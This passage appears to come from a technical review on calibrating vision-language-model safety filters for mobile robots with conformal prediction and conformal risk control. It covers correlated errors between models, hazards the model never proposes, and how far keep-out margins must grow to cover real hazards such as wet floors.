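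Even perfect calibration would not limit missed hazards. In the test by Tabbara and colleagues, Gemini answered "safe" for 109 violations and 238 safe images, so 69% of its "safe" answers were right. If only one image in a hundred showed a violation and the model's error rates stayed the same, 99.5% of its "safe" answers would be right. A stated confidence of 99.5% would then be perfectly calibrated, yet the model would still miss 44% of violations. Calibrated confidence describes how often an answer is right among all the cases where the model gives it, while the miss rate is the share of hazards the model fails to detect. An engineer can bound the miss rate by calibrating a conformal threshold on hazardous scenes alone.

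### Why agreement between models is not a bound

If three models each missed 10% of hazards independently, all three would miss the same hazard only one time in a thousand. But models trained on much of the same data can miss the same hazards. If web photographs of shallow puddles rarely have captions that mention the water, every model trained on them may overlook such puddles.

Suppose all models miss the same 4% of hazards and each independently misses another 6%, for a total of 10% each. The chance that all of them miss a hazard is about 4.02% with three models and 4% with twenty. Adding more models can't bring it below 4%, because they all share those errors.

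Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An engineer who builds an ensemble from the best available models may therefore be choosing models that tend to make the same mistakes.

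Those questions were text only, but *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found a similar pattern in 17 VLMs from eight families. Models in a family share an architecture and much of their training. The 17 models' errors overlapped so much that they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On one collection of about 20,000 image questions, a weighted vote was right 86.7% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was mostly right but the majority outvoted it every time. All 17 models were wrong on another 1.1%. Independent models with the same accuracies would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a billion, so the gap is very large even if some of the labels were faulty.

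The evidence is mixed on how much using models with different designs reduces shared errors. Bugaud found that models' accuracy on individual questions had a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them, whereas *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between architectures on college-level questions. None of these studies measured how often models miss the same physical hazards, so an engineer would have to count those shared misses on her own labelled scenes.

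Disagreement between VLMs is more useful than agreement. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which used several VLMs to find false statements in image descriptions, reports that the models tended to disagree where human annotators also disagreed, so a split vote is a good reason for caution. Models that agree can still share a mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes eleven questions on which three separately trained VLMs gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while making little use of the image.

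The engineer can still turn agreement into a bound by using it as a nonconformity score. She scores each calibration hazard by the share of models that answered "no hazard" and computes the threshold as usual. Shared errors limit how low she can set the allowed error rate before the bound stops being useful. If all the models miss the same 4% of hazards, an allowed error rate of 5% is achievable with enough calibration scenes. An allowed rate of 1% raises the threshold to 1, so the robot must assume a hazard even when every model has found none.

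### What conformal prediction gains from better confidence

In the table of ten scenes, an engineer could replace the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 with the observed frequencies 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. On those scenes, ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.20, but the scenes stay in the same order, so AUROC remains 0.74. If the conformal threshold for including "hazard" was a probability of at least 0.6, it becomes at least 0.5. The same six scenes meet it, so the prediction sets do not change.

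The same is true of any recalibration of a yes-or-no judgment that keeps the scenes ranked in the same order, including Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes. With more than two possible answers, recalibration can change how scores rank between scenes, so the prediction sets may become smaller or larger. In that case, the engineer should fit the recalibration on separate data.

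To get smaller sets or fewer false alarms, she needs a score that better separates hazardous scenes from safe ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the robot must catch 95% of hazards, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 gives false alarms in about 74% of safe scenes. The rate falls to 25% at an AUROC of 0.95 and 5% at 0.99. VL-Calibration reached an AUROC of 0.763 at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hazard score of similar quality would satisfy the bound but make the robot avoid most safe floors.

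## What can be guaranteed when the model writes its own list of possible constraints?

The thresholds described so far choose among answers that someone fixed in advance, such as "safe" and "hazardous". A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such list. In the hospital corridor, Gemma 3 wrote its own constraints from four spatial operators and the objects it identified. In the tabletop system of Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, the VLM names both the pairs of objects that are dangerous together and the spatial relations to avoid. An engineer can score the entries on a model-written list and calibrate a threshold for keeping them. But no threshold can add a missing entry, such as one for the wet-floor sign, which Gemma 3 left out when it listed a trash can and a table.

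### Two ways to miss a hazard

The robot misses a hazard if the model never proposes it, or if the model proposes it and the threshold then rejects it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, split the errors of question-answering models in this way. For hazards, their equation becomes

P(missed) = P(not proposed) + P(rejected | proposed) × P(proposed)

Suppose the VLM fails to propose 3% of hazards and the threshold rejects 5% of those it does propose. Of 1,000 hazards, 30 never reach the list, and the threshold removes 48 or 49 of the other 970. The robot misses 7.85% of hazards, although the engineer calibrated the threshold for 5%. To miss only 5% in total, she would have to calibrate it for about 2.1%. If the VLM left out 6% of hazards, she couldn't reach 5% even by accepting everything it proposed.

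The first term is easy to overlook because calibration needs a score for the true answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that the usual score is undefined when the model has produced no acceptable answer. Some methods discard such cases, so their guarantee applies only to hazards that the model proposes.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) instead gives these cases a score of infinity. With 99 hazardous corridors and a 5% error rate, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. It is finite if the model left no more than four of the hazards off its list, and the 5% then includes both kinds of miss. If the model left off five or more, the threshold is infinite, and the engineer knows that this model cannot meet her target.

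Hu and colleagues also bound the first term separately. If the model fails to propose m of n calibration hazards, the chance that it will fail to propose the next one is at most (m + 1)/(n + 1), on average over calibration sets. Adding 1 to m counts the new hazard as unproposed, which is the worst case. If the model fails to propose the hazard in 3 of 99 corridors, the bound is 4%. Combining this with a 5% rejection rate among proposed hazards gives 8.8%. Knowing the two terms separately helps the engineer decide whether to improve the model or the threshold.

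The first term can dominate. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) used three small language models to sample 50 answers to each of about 2,000 short questions, and calibrated for 90% coverage. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and question set reached that level. In 16 of the 18, coverage equalled the share of questions for which at least one of the 50 answers was right. That share was 36.7% for Qwen3-8B on one set of difficult factual questions. These figures don't predict how often a VLM will overlook a sign in plain view, because noticing one may be much easier than answering obscure trivia.

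### A "none of the above" option

The engineer can add to every list an entry that means "there is a danger here that is not on the list". KnowNo, the robot planner of Ren and colleagues, includes such an entry among its five options. If the true hazard is missing from the list, a prediction set that contains this entry counts as covering the truth.

The safety filter can't enforce that entry, because it names no object or place from which to compute h. The entry protects the robot only if the robot stops or someone can then point out the hazard. *Conf-Gen* (2026) notes that adding an "Abstain" element can always restore the formal guarantee, but that a set containing it guarantees nothing substantive. The "cover or abstain" guarantee in *Black-Box Reliability Certification* holds even for a system that never produces an acceptable answer, so a robot that stopped at the entrance to every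 corridor would satisfy it.

The option is therefore useful only to the extent that the robot can tell when its list is incomplete. Azizi built a detector for this from the 50 sampled answers. The resulting sets either contained the right answer or correctly flagged that it was missing for 92.4% of questions. But the detector flagged 45.9% of questions, and the answer was missing in only 56.9% of those. At those rates, a robot would call for help in nearly half of its scenes, often unnecessarily.

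*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guards against constant abstention by also guaranteeing that the model will answer a minimum share of questions. When the model did answer, it was right 75% of the time on average across six sets of questions. That accuracy may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it is too low for a robot deciding whether to drive past a wet floor.

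### Sampling until the set is probably good enough

If one list may be incomplete, the robot can ask for several. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrated a rule for when to stop asking. Their program works as follows:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below one threshold, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above another. Otherwise, add it to the set.
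3. After each addition, compute a confidence score for the whole set. Stop if the score reaches a third threshold, and otherwise sample again, up to a fixed limit.

The engineer chooses the three thresholds by trying many combinations on labelled scenes. For each combination, she counts the scenes where the final set contains no acceptable answer. She then computes the probability of getting that many failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε, the highest she will tolerate. A combination passes if this probability is small enough. With 100 scenes, ε = 5% and a single combination to test at the 5% level, the combination passes only if it fails on at most one scene, because two or fewer failures would occur 11.8% of the time even at a true failure rate of 5%.

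When she tests several combinations, she applies a stricter limit so that the chance of any bad one passing is at most δ. From those that pass, she picks one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the final sets contain an acceptable answer at least 1 − ε of the time. The proof requires independent scenes from one distribution.

If the model too often produces no acceptable answer within the sampling limit, no combination passes, and the method returns "null" instead of a threshold. The engineer therefore learns during calibration that her target cannot be met. The robot gets no such warning in an individual corridor. If every sampled list omits the wet-floor sign, the program still stops and returns a set, and this counts toward the share ε of failures that the guarantee permits.

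Allowing more attempts has a limited effect because the model evidently gets some questions wrong almost every time. Hu and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave no acceptable answer to 17.8% of trivia questions in five attempts and 10.7% in twenty. If each attempt at each question had the same independent chance of success, the failure rate after twenty attempts would be about 0.1%. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the failure rate fell only from 6.9% to 4.5%. Twenty attempts, the limit that Quach and colleagues used, would also take 88 seconds if run one after another at the speed of the VLM in the hospital corridor.

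*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses the samples to estimate the "missing mass", the probability that the model's next answer will be new. The Good–Turing estimate of this is the share of samples whose answer occurred exactly once. If ten samples all give the same list without the sign, the estimate is zero. The estimate measures what the model might still output, which can differ greatly from what is on the floor. In Azizi's tests, a flag based on this estimate had an AUROC of only 0.55 at detecting missing answers, compared with 0.78 for his own detector.

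### Checklists and default margins

The engineer can write the list herself instead of relying on the model's proposals. The robot then queries the VLM about each item, such as whether there is a wet floor, a trailing cable, or a hot surface. Each question has a fixed set of answers, so ordinary class-conditional calibration applies. The proposal error now depends on which constraints she left off the list.

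*Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards for robots, started with 57 candidate subtypes and kept the 17 that were relevant to robotic manipulation and feasible to simulate. The six remaining categories are fire, heat contact, collision, electrical hazards, poisoning and property damage, none of which obviously includes slipping. This selection is sensible for a benchmark, but a delivery robot that used the same list would never check for wet floors.

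Calibration won't reveal the gap if the engineer also uses the checklist to decide which hazards to photograph. She needs scenes from a source independent of it, such as accident reports or a walk through the building with its cleaners. She can then count the hazards missing from the list and apply the (m + 1)/(n + 1) bound. Longer lists omit fewer hazards but raise more false alarms. If each of 17 questions produced a false alarm in 5% of safe scenes, independently of the others, 58% of safe scenes would have at least one.

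A default margin requires even less of the model. The robot keeps a set distance from every object it detects unless the VLM identifies the object as harmless. An unfamiliar folding sign then gets a margin even if the model cannot interpret it. The same default would protect Wang and colleagues' robot, which starts with an empty dictionary of labels. It also turns the statistical problem into a yes-or-no question about each detected object, and the engineer can bound how often the model wrongly answers "harmless".

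The robot may still fail to detect an object. A clear puddle or a thin cable may not stand out from the floor in depth data. Some dangers also come from how harmless objects are placed relative to each other, like the cup of water above the laptop, and a margin around each object may be the wrong rule for them. Margins also use up space. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide with half-metre-deep cabinets along both walls, half-metre margins leave a passage of 0.4 metres, too narrow for many robots.

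### Why deleting doubtful constraints makes things worse

Much research on guarantees for generated text aims to prevent false statements. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a model's answer into separate claims, score each one and delete those below a calibrated threshold. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the remaining claims are correct. On short biographies, deleting low-scoring claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80%.

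Others have applied the idea to images. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, reduced the share of false claims in one model's scene descriptions from 87.8% to 10.0%. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CEBC*, check the objects a model mentions against a separate object detector, using a calibrated threshold for the detector's confidence, and remove or rewrite unsupported mentions. This check could stop a robot from avoiding hazards that exist only in the model's output.

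Deletion can remove constraints that guard against real hazards. Suppose a VLM proposes a constraint around the wet-floor sign with a confidence of 0.6 and a needless one around a rug with 0.7. Any threshold that removes the rug constraint also removes the one around the sign. This counts as a success because the list is now empty and so contains no false constraint. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof depends on this convention, and *IntroConformal* (2026), a version for VLMs, likewise defines the risk as zero when no claims remain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that deletion also can't add anything the original answer lacked.

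Strict targets can remove most of a model's claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied a 95% target to answers that two language models had based on retrieved documents. Only 4% to 31% of claims remained, depending on the model and the questions, and between 49% and 90% of answers were left empty. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) reports a similar result for a VLM's claims about which objects are in an image. Reducing the error rate to 5% required removing 82% of the claims. If half of the original claims were true, only about a third of the true ones would remain.

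Deletion methods bound the chance that any kept constraint is false, but a robot needs a bound on the chance that any true constraint has been deleted. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides this second kind of bound for summaries that must not omit important sentences. Applied to constraints, the method scores each calibration scene by the lowest confidence the model assigned to any true constraint in that scene. The threshold is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of these scores, and the robot keeps every constraint whose confidence is at or above it.

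With 99 scenes and α = 5%, the threshold is the fifth smallest value. By the same rank argument as for a single answer, the robot keeps all the true constraints in at least 95% of scenes, along with any false ones that score above the threshold.

Kuwahara and colleagues had a complete list of candidates because their summaries consist of sentences from the document itself. A VLM's list may omit a true constraint. The engineer can assign minus infinity to a scene where this happens, but five such scenes among the 99 would use up the whole allowance. If she instead pairs every item on a checklist with every detected object, her list will miss only constraints that involve undetected objects or dangers not on the checklist.

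### When a proposal counts as the true constraint

All these calculations assume that someone can tell whether a proposed constraint is the true one. The label might read "AROUND(wet floor sign)" while the model outputs "NEAR(yellow board)" or "keep off the slippery area". Deciding whether these are the same requires a matching rule, and the choice of rule can change the results more than the choice of model. Hu and colleagues varied only the rule for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with five answers per question. When they accepted answers with a text similarity of at least 0.5, the model failed to propose an acceptable answer for 1.1% of questions. The failure rate was 13.5% with a threshold of 0.7, and 17.8% when the answer and the reference each had to imply the other.

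A guarantee applies only to the rule that the engineer used in calibration to decide whether an answer was acceptable. Quach and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if this rule is strict, meaning that it never accepts an unacceptable answer. A strict rule may reject some good answers, which makes the sets larger than necessary. A loose rule can break the bound. If "NEAR(yellow board)" matches the label but the segmentation model then outlines a yellow notice on the wall, the answer counts as a success in the calibration data even though the robot drives through the water. For a safety filter, comparing the regions of floor that two constraints close off makes more sense than comparing their wording.

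Engineers often use a language model to do the matching, but it may miss hazards that the list omits. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that automated judges of AI-written clinical notes tend to overlook omissions. The instructions for one judge in production use stated that information missing from a note was not an error. Engineers should therefore give a judge of constraint lists the true hazards one at a time and have it check whether the list contains each one, since a judge asked only whether the list looks correct may overlook omissions in the same way.

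The engineer must also decide whether one match is enough. Azizi gives the example of South Africa's capital, a question with three valid answers depending on which branch of government the user means. A prediction set containing any one of them is enough there, but a robot in a corridor with a wet floor, a trailing cable and an open hatch needs all three constraints. If the set includes each constraint with a probability of 95%, it includes all three 85.7% of the time when the errors are independent, and possibly as little as 85% when they are not. Kuwahara and colleagues' method avoids this problem because its score depends on the weakest true constraint in the scene. The method can also accept a fraction of the true constraints, such as four out of five, but this makes little sense when the missing one is a serious hazard such as the open hatch.

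Conformal language modeling guarantees only that the set contains at least one acceptable answer. An engineer can still use it by counting a list as acceptable only when it contains every true constraint. Quach and colleagues did something similar with chest X-rays, where a generated report had to agree with the radiologist's on all 14 labels. Because the method doesn't identify which list is complete, the robot has to enforce every constraint on every list in the set. It then enforces all the true constraints whenever the set contains a complete list, but it also enforces the false ones from every list.

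Finally, people may disagree about which constraints are true, sometimes because one labeller has overlooked something. Suppose each of three labellers independently has a 40% chance of noticing a faint puddle. A majority vote marks it as a hazard 35% of the time, whereas marking anything that at least one of them noticed catches it 78% of the time. Quach and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one reliable way to judge answers, but for hazards it can discard a correct observation that only one labeller made. The 95% guarantee would then apply to hazards that most people notice, which are probably also the easiest for the model to identify.

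In other cases, labellers see the same scene but want different things. One person would let the robot drive over an expensive rug and another wouldn't, and more careful labelling won't resolve the disagreement. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that a doctor and a hospital administrator, who need different details from the same notes, could each label the calibration data and get their own threshold. The rug's owner could likewise label the robot's calibration data, and the guarantee would then cover the constraints they consider necessary.

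## How much must a keep-out region grow to cover the real hazard?

Even when a VLM correctly outputs AROUND(wet floor sign), the keep-out region may be too small to cover the puddle. This could happen in the hospital corridor, where the program widened the sign's outline by a fixed number of pixels. An engineer can instead use conformal risk control (CRC) to choose how far to widen the outline, based on labelled scenes. CRC extends conformal prediction to errors that vary in size, such as the share of a puddle that lies outside the keep-out region.

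### A bound on the average loss

Let λ be the amount by which the system grows each region. For every calibration scene, the engineer computes a loss, here the share of the hazard's area still outside the region after growth λ. CRC requires that the loss never rises as λ grows, that it never exceeds some maximum B, and that it reaches zero at the largest λ available. For a share of area, B is 1. With n scenes, CRC picks the smallest λ for which

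(n/(n + 1)) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss in a new scene is then at most α.

To see why, suppose the engineer also knew the loss in the new scene. She could then find λ*, the smallest growth at which the average loss over all n + 1 scenes is at most α. If the scenes are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ* is at most α. She doesn't know the new loss, so the rule uses the largest possible loss, B. The λ it selects is therefore at least λ*, and since growing the region never raises the loss, the new scene's expected loss is still at most α.

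With 200 scenes and α = 0.05, the condition is (200/201) × average loss + 1/201 ≤ 0.05, so the average calibration loss must be at most 0.04525. The 200 losses may therefore add up to 9.05, equivalent to leaving slightly more than nine hazards entirely uncovered. The rule is only slightly conservative. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that if the losses vary continuously, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 0.040 here. Because B/(n + 1) must not exceed α, a 5% target again needs at least 19 scenes. With exactly 19, the regions would have to cover every calibration hazard completely.

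### Two ways to grow a mask

A segmentation model usually gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the object, and the predicted mask contains the pixels above some threshold, often 0.5. The mask can be grown by lowering that threshold or by dilation, which adds a band of fixed width around the outline. With either method, increasing the growth parameter λ keeps everything already in the region, so the uncovered share of the hazard cannot increase.

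Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, compared the two methods on images of polyps (growths in the colon). They calibrated each method to cover a chosen share of the polyp's pixels in a chosen share of images. The table gives the average area of the grown region as a multiple of the original mask's area.

| Share of images | Share of each polyp's pixels | Dilation | Lower threshold |
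|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.78 | 8.95 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 2.03 | 15.00 |
| 95% | 90% | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| 95% | 99% | 4.14 | 15.19 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 4.84 | 16.06 |

The methods perform about equally when a tenth of the polyp may stay uncovered. Covering the last few percent requires a threshold so low that it admits large patches of background. Mossina and Friedrich attribute this to noise in the pixel scores. Dilation doesn't use those scores, so it also works with a commercial model that returns only a mask. The engineer must choose the shape of the band before looking at the calibration data, for the same reason that she must fix a nonconformity score in advance.

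Dilation works poorly when the mask omits a separate part of the hazard. If a corridor has two puddles and the mask covers only one, the mask must expand across all the dry floor between them to reach the other. A lower threshold might pick up the second puddle directly. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) objects that dilation only ever modifies one prediction, and offers a method that returns several alternative masks. A robot unsure which yellow board is the warning sign could then avoid the areas around all of them.

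### What an average of 5% can hide

CRC treats two systems as equal if they have the same average loss. A system that covers nineteen hazards completely and misses the twentieth has an average loss of 5%, as does one that leaves 5% of every hazard uncovered. The first lets the robot drive through one puddle in twenty, while the second leaves a thin strip of water outside every keep-out region, possibly on the side where the robot passes.

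*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) reports that standard CRC leaves some images with very high miss rates while others have almost none. Misses can also be uneven within a scene. If a puddle fills 980 pixels and a trailing cable fills 20, a region that covers the puddle but omits the cable has a loss of only 2%. The engineer can avoid hiding such a miss by computing the uncovered share of each hazard separately and using the largest as the scene's loss.

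She can also bound the average loss over the worst scenes, called conditional value-at-risk. If the system misses one hazard in twenty completely and covers the rest, the average loss over the worst tenth of scenes is 50%, so a 5% limit on that average would rule the system out. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends CRC to this measure. To limit the average over the worst tenth, the simplest version of the method multiplies every loss by ten, including the assumed worst case B. A 5% limit then requires at least 199 scenes, compared with 19 for the ordinary average. Yeh and colleagues tested tail-risk control on financial losses from battery storage, not on images.

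### The radius that covers the whole hazard

For a safety filter, requiring the region to cover the whole hazard is simpler. In each calibration scene, the engineer finds the smallest radius by which the predicted region must grow to do this. If there are several hazards, she takes the largest of their radii. This radius is an ordinary nonconformity score, so split conformal prediction applies. With 200 calibration scenes and a 5% error rate, the threshold is the 191st smallest radius, and growing the predicted regions in a new scene by that radius covers every hazard with a probability of at least 95%.

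The two methods can give very different margins on the same data. Suppose a margin of 0.3 metres covers all the water in 180 of 200 corridors and leaves 40% of it uncovered in each of the other 20. The average loss is 0.04, so CRC accepts 0.3 metres, although one corridor in ten still has uncovered water. The needed-radius method allows at most nine corridors with uncovered water, so it uses the eleventh smallest of the radii needed in those 20 corridors, which might be 1.1 metres. That margin around a 0.3-metre-wide sign in the middle of a 2.4-metre-wide corridor blocks the full width.

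The extra margin comes from a few badly drawn masks. In Mossina and Friedrich's polyp tests, the expanded mask had to cover at least 90% of each polyp's pixels in a set share of images. Raising that share from 90% to 95% increased the average margin from about 6 dilation steps to 41. One remedy is to let a small part of a hazard's area, such as 1%, go uncovered, so that a few stray labelled pixels don't set the margin. This may be harmless for a large puddle, but 1% of a long cable can be enough to catch a wheel.

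### Hazards that no radius can reach

If the detector misses a hazard completely, there is no mask to grow, so the needed radius is infinite. In CRC, the loss then stays at 1 for every λ, which violates the condition that the loss must eventually reach zero. With 200 scenes and a 5% target, the total loss can be at most 9.05, so a tenth such miss makes the target unreachable at any finite radius. In general, if the detector completely misses more than a share α of hazards, calibration on enough scenes will find no radius that meets the target.

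*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a study of railway signals, also has a narrower guarantee because it computes its margins only from true boxes that the detector found. A train operator would need a separate bound on missed signals.

Object detectors produce many candidate boxes and discard those with low confidence. To account for objects missed this way, Andéol and colleagues first calibrate the confidence threshold for keeping a box. They then calibrate the margin around the remaining boxes and, separately, a set of possible labels for each. An engineer with a total error allowance of 5% might assign 2% to hazards the detector misses and 3% to margins that are too small. Lowering the confidence threshold also keeps more false detections, each of which gets a margin. If the detector produces no candidate box near a clear puddle at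 any confidence, the method cannot recover the puddle.

### From the image to the floor

A margin of a fixed number of pixels covers more floor at a greater distance, as in the hospital corridor, and its length along the camera's line of sight grows faster than its width. For a camera half a metre above the floor, with pixel rows a tenth of a degree apart, one row spans about 3 centimetres of floor at a distance of 3 metres and 17 centimetres at 7 metres. Extending a standing sign's outline upward also takes in whatever the camera sees behind the sign, which may be dry floor several metres away.

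Depth errors add to mask errors. If the mask stops 0.3 metres short of the near edge of a puddle and the depth camera places everything 0.4 metres too far away, the keep-out region starts 0.7 metres beyond the puddle's true edge. If the engineer calibrates a margin for each error at 95% and adds them, the total is guaranteed to be large enough only 90% of the time. A better method is to project the mask onto the floor, compare the result with the true region, and calibrate a single radius in metres. That radius covers errors in the mask, the depth and the robot's estimated position together. This requires labels on the floor itself, for example from tape laid around each puddle.

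*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calibrated such a radius for a four-legged robot walking among chairs. A detector drew three-dimensional boxes around the chairs. Each simulated room's score was the smallest expansion, applied to every side of every box, that enclosed all the true obstacles from every sampled robot position. Covering 85% of new rooms required expanding the boxes by 0.73 metres on each side, so a box half a metre wide became almost two metres wide.

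A comparison method averaged the errors over positions instead of taking the worst, which gave a margin of 0.02 metres. Dixit and colleagues tested both margins in 30 real arrangements of chairs. The robot stayed safe in 90% of trials with the larger margin. With the smaller one, it mistook part of an obstacle for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

The robot can shrink large boxes and recover free space as it walks by keeping only the region where boxes from different views overlap. This overlap still contains the obstacles with the stated probability, because the calibrated boxes enclose them from all positions at once with that probability. The method works for stationary obstacles, and the practical calibration counts only errors on objects within the camera's view. A depth sensor can also measure the shape of a chair, whereas the system would have to infer the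 extent of a wet floor from much weaker visual evidence.

### A set of labels for every map cell

A keep-out region can also be too small because the object has the wrong label. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that must reach a goal while keeping a different distance from each type of object. The robot divides its surroundings into cells and combines camera and depth readings over time to estimate the probability of each label in each cell. The method doesn't assume that these probabilities are accurate.

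Their calibration produces a set of labels for every cell. In a calibration environment, where the true labels are known, the error at a cell is one minus the probability the map gives the true label. The environment's score is the largest error over all observed cells, all times and all paths the robot could take. The threshold ŝ is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. In a new environment, each cell's set contains every label to which the map gives a probability of at least 1 − ŝ.

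Taking the maximum matters because a map has many cells. The test environments measured 70 by 25 metres, with one-metre cells. If the robot observed all 1,750 cells and each prediction set had a separate 95% chance of containing the true label, about 88 sets would miss it on average. Using the maximum as a single score for the whole environment ensures that all the sets contain their true labels simultaneously with a probability of at least 1 − α.

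The planner then gives each cell the most cautious label in its set. The required distances were 4 metres from a person, 2 from a truck, 1 from a car and 0.5 from a tree, plus one metre for cell size. A cell that might hold a tree or a person is therefore treated as a person. If this leaves no path to the goal, the robot explores near ambiguous cells until their sets shrink. The proof assumes that this exploration eventually succeeds and that the planner finds a path whenever one exists.

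Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated on 50 simulated environments and tested on 61 others. Every environment contained a person, a car, a truck and nine trees, and the person was often near the trees. Because a robot can take infinitely many paths, they computed each score from only ten paths. They compared their planner with two alternatives that used the same map. One used the most likely label in each cell. The other treated the map's probabilities as accurate and added labels to a set until their total probability reached the target.

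| Planner | Target | All label sets correct | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.36% | 98.36% | 74.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.16% | 96.72% | 71.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.89% | 95.08% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 95% | 58.33% | 93.33% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.67% | 76.67% | 66.1 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 85% | 35% | 75% | 62.5 m |
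| Most likely label | none | 10.17% | 65.57% | 48.9 m |

Most failures of the two alternatives occurred when trees partly hid the person. The map labelled the person's cell "tree", and the robot came too close before it could correct the mistake. In one such case, the calibrated set contained "tree", "person" and "free space", so the robot kept its distance. This caution made the average path at the 95% target about 50% longer than the path based on the most likely labels.

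With 61 test environments, the share of fully correct maps is uncertain by three or four percentage points, so 93.36% is compatible with the 95% target. Safe missions are more common than fully correct maps because a wrong label does no harm if the robot never goes near it. With a 90% target, calibrating on one, five or twenty paths instead of ten gave between 87.7% and 90.3% correct maps. The theory guarantees the target only when calibration covers every possible path.

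The guarantee also assumes that the robot knows its own position, sees in all directions at least as far as the largest required distance, and gets a measurement from every occupied cell in view. A cell without a measurement counts as free space, so an object that returns no depth reading gets no label set. The simulated robot's camera covered only 90 degrees, but the researchers saw no mission fail because of this. The labels also come from a fixed list, which Wang and colleagues criticise as unsuited to robots that meet new kinds of object.

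Sundarsingh and colleagues then changed the test environments without recalibrating. They placed between one and ten trees at random instead of nine in fixed rows, and simulated dusk and dawn instead of midday. With a 90% target, the share of maps with all labels covered fell from 90.16% to 80.33%. The share of safe missions fell less, from 96.72% to 93.44%, probably because the robot had room to avoid many of the mislabelled cells. The number and placement of trees had more effect than the light. When they tested a real robot with the same simulated calibration data, its path grew from 24.4 metres at a 90% target to 25.8 metres at 99%, but they give no success rates for those runs.

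### Making the regions fit better

Recent methods for conformal risk control (CRC) are designed to spread misses more evenly, limit false positives and produce smaller regions. Most of the evidence is medical, and several studies use the same collections of polyp images. Exceptions include *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025). A polyp usually has an edge that a specialist can trace, but a thin film of water may have no visible edge, so the improvements may not be the same size on floors.

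A single pixel threshold misses more of the hazard in some images than in others because the model's confidence varies between images. If a clear puddle's pixels have probabilities near 0.9 and a faint one's near 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 includes all of the first puddle and none of the second. Luo and Zhou instead select the most probable pixels in each image until the selection accounts for a calibrated share of that image's total probability. This requires accurate pixel probabilities, because a faint puddle of 5,000 pixels at 0.3 contributes 1,500 to the total, while 100,000 background pixels at 0.02 contribute 2,000. Luo and Zhou therefore recalibrate the probabilities first, and in one version also use separate thresholds for different groups of images. On polyp images, their methods kept the average miss rate within its target and made the miss rate vary less between images.

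Other researchers divide the data into groups and calibrate each one separately. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) separates pixels near the predicted outline from those farther away. That division would suit a robot, since a modest dilation can cover errors near the outline but not a missed second puddle across the corridor. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses groups with too few cases by controlling the average risk across groups, though this average can again hide a high risk for a rare type of hazard.

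*Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) limits false positives by shrinking the mask, either by raising the pixel threshold or by trimming the mask's edges. It required false positives to make up at most 1% of the original mask's area in 90% of images. On average, raising the threshold kept 53% of that area and trimming kept 27%. The correctly marked part of the polyp fell from 87% of the original area to 53% with the higher threshold and 25% with trimming, so most of what trimming removed was real polyp.

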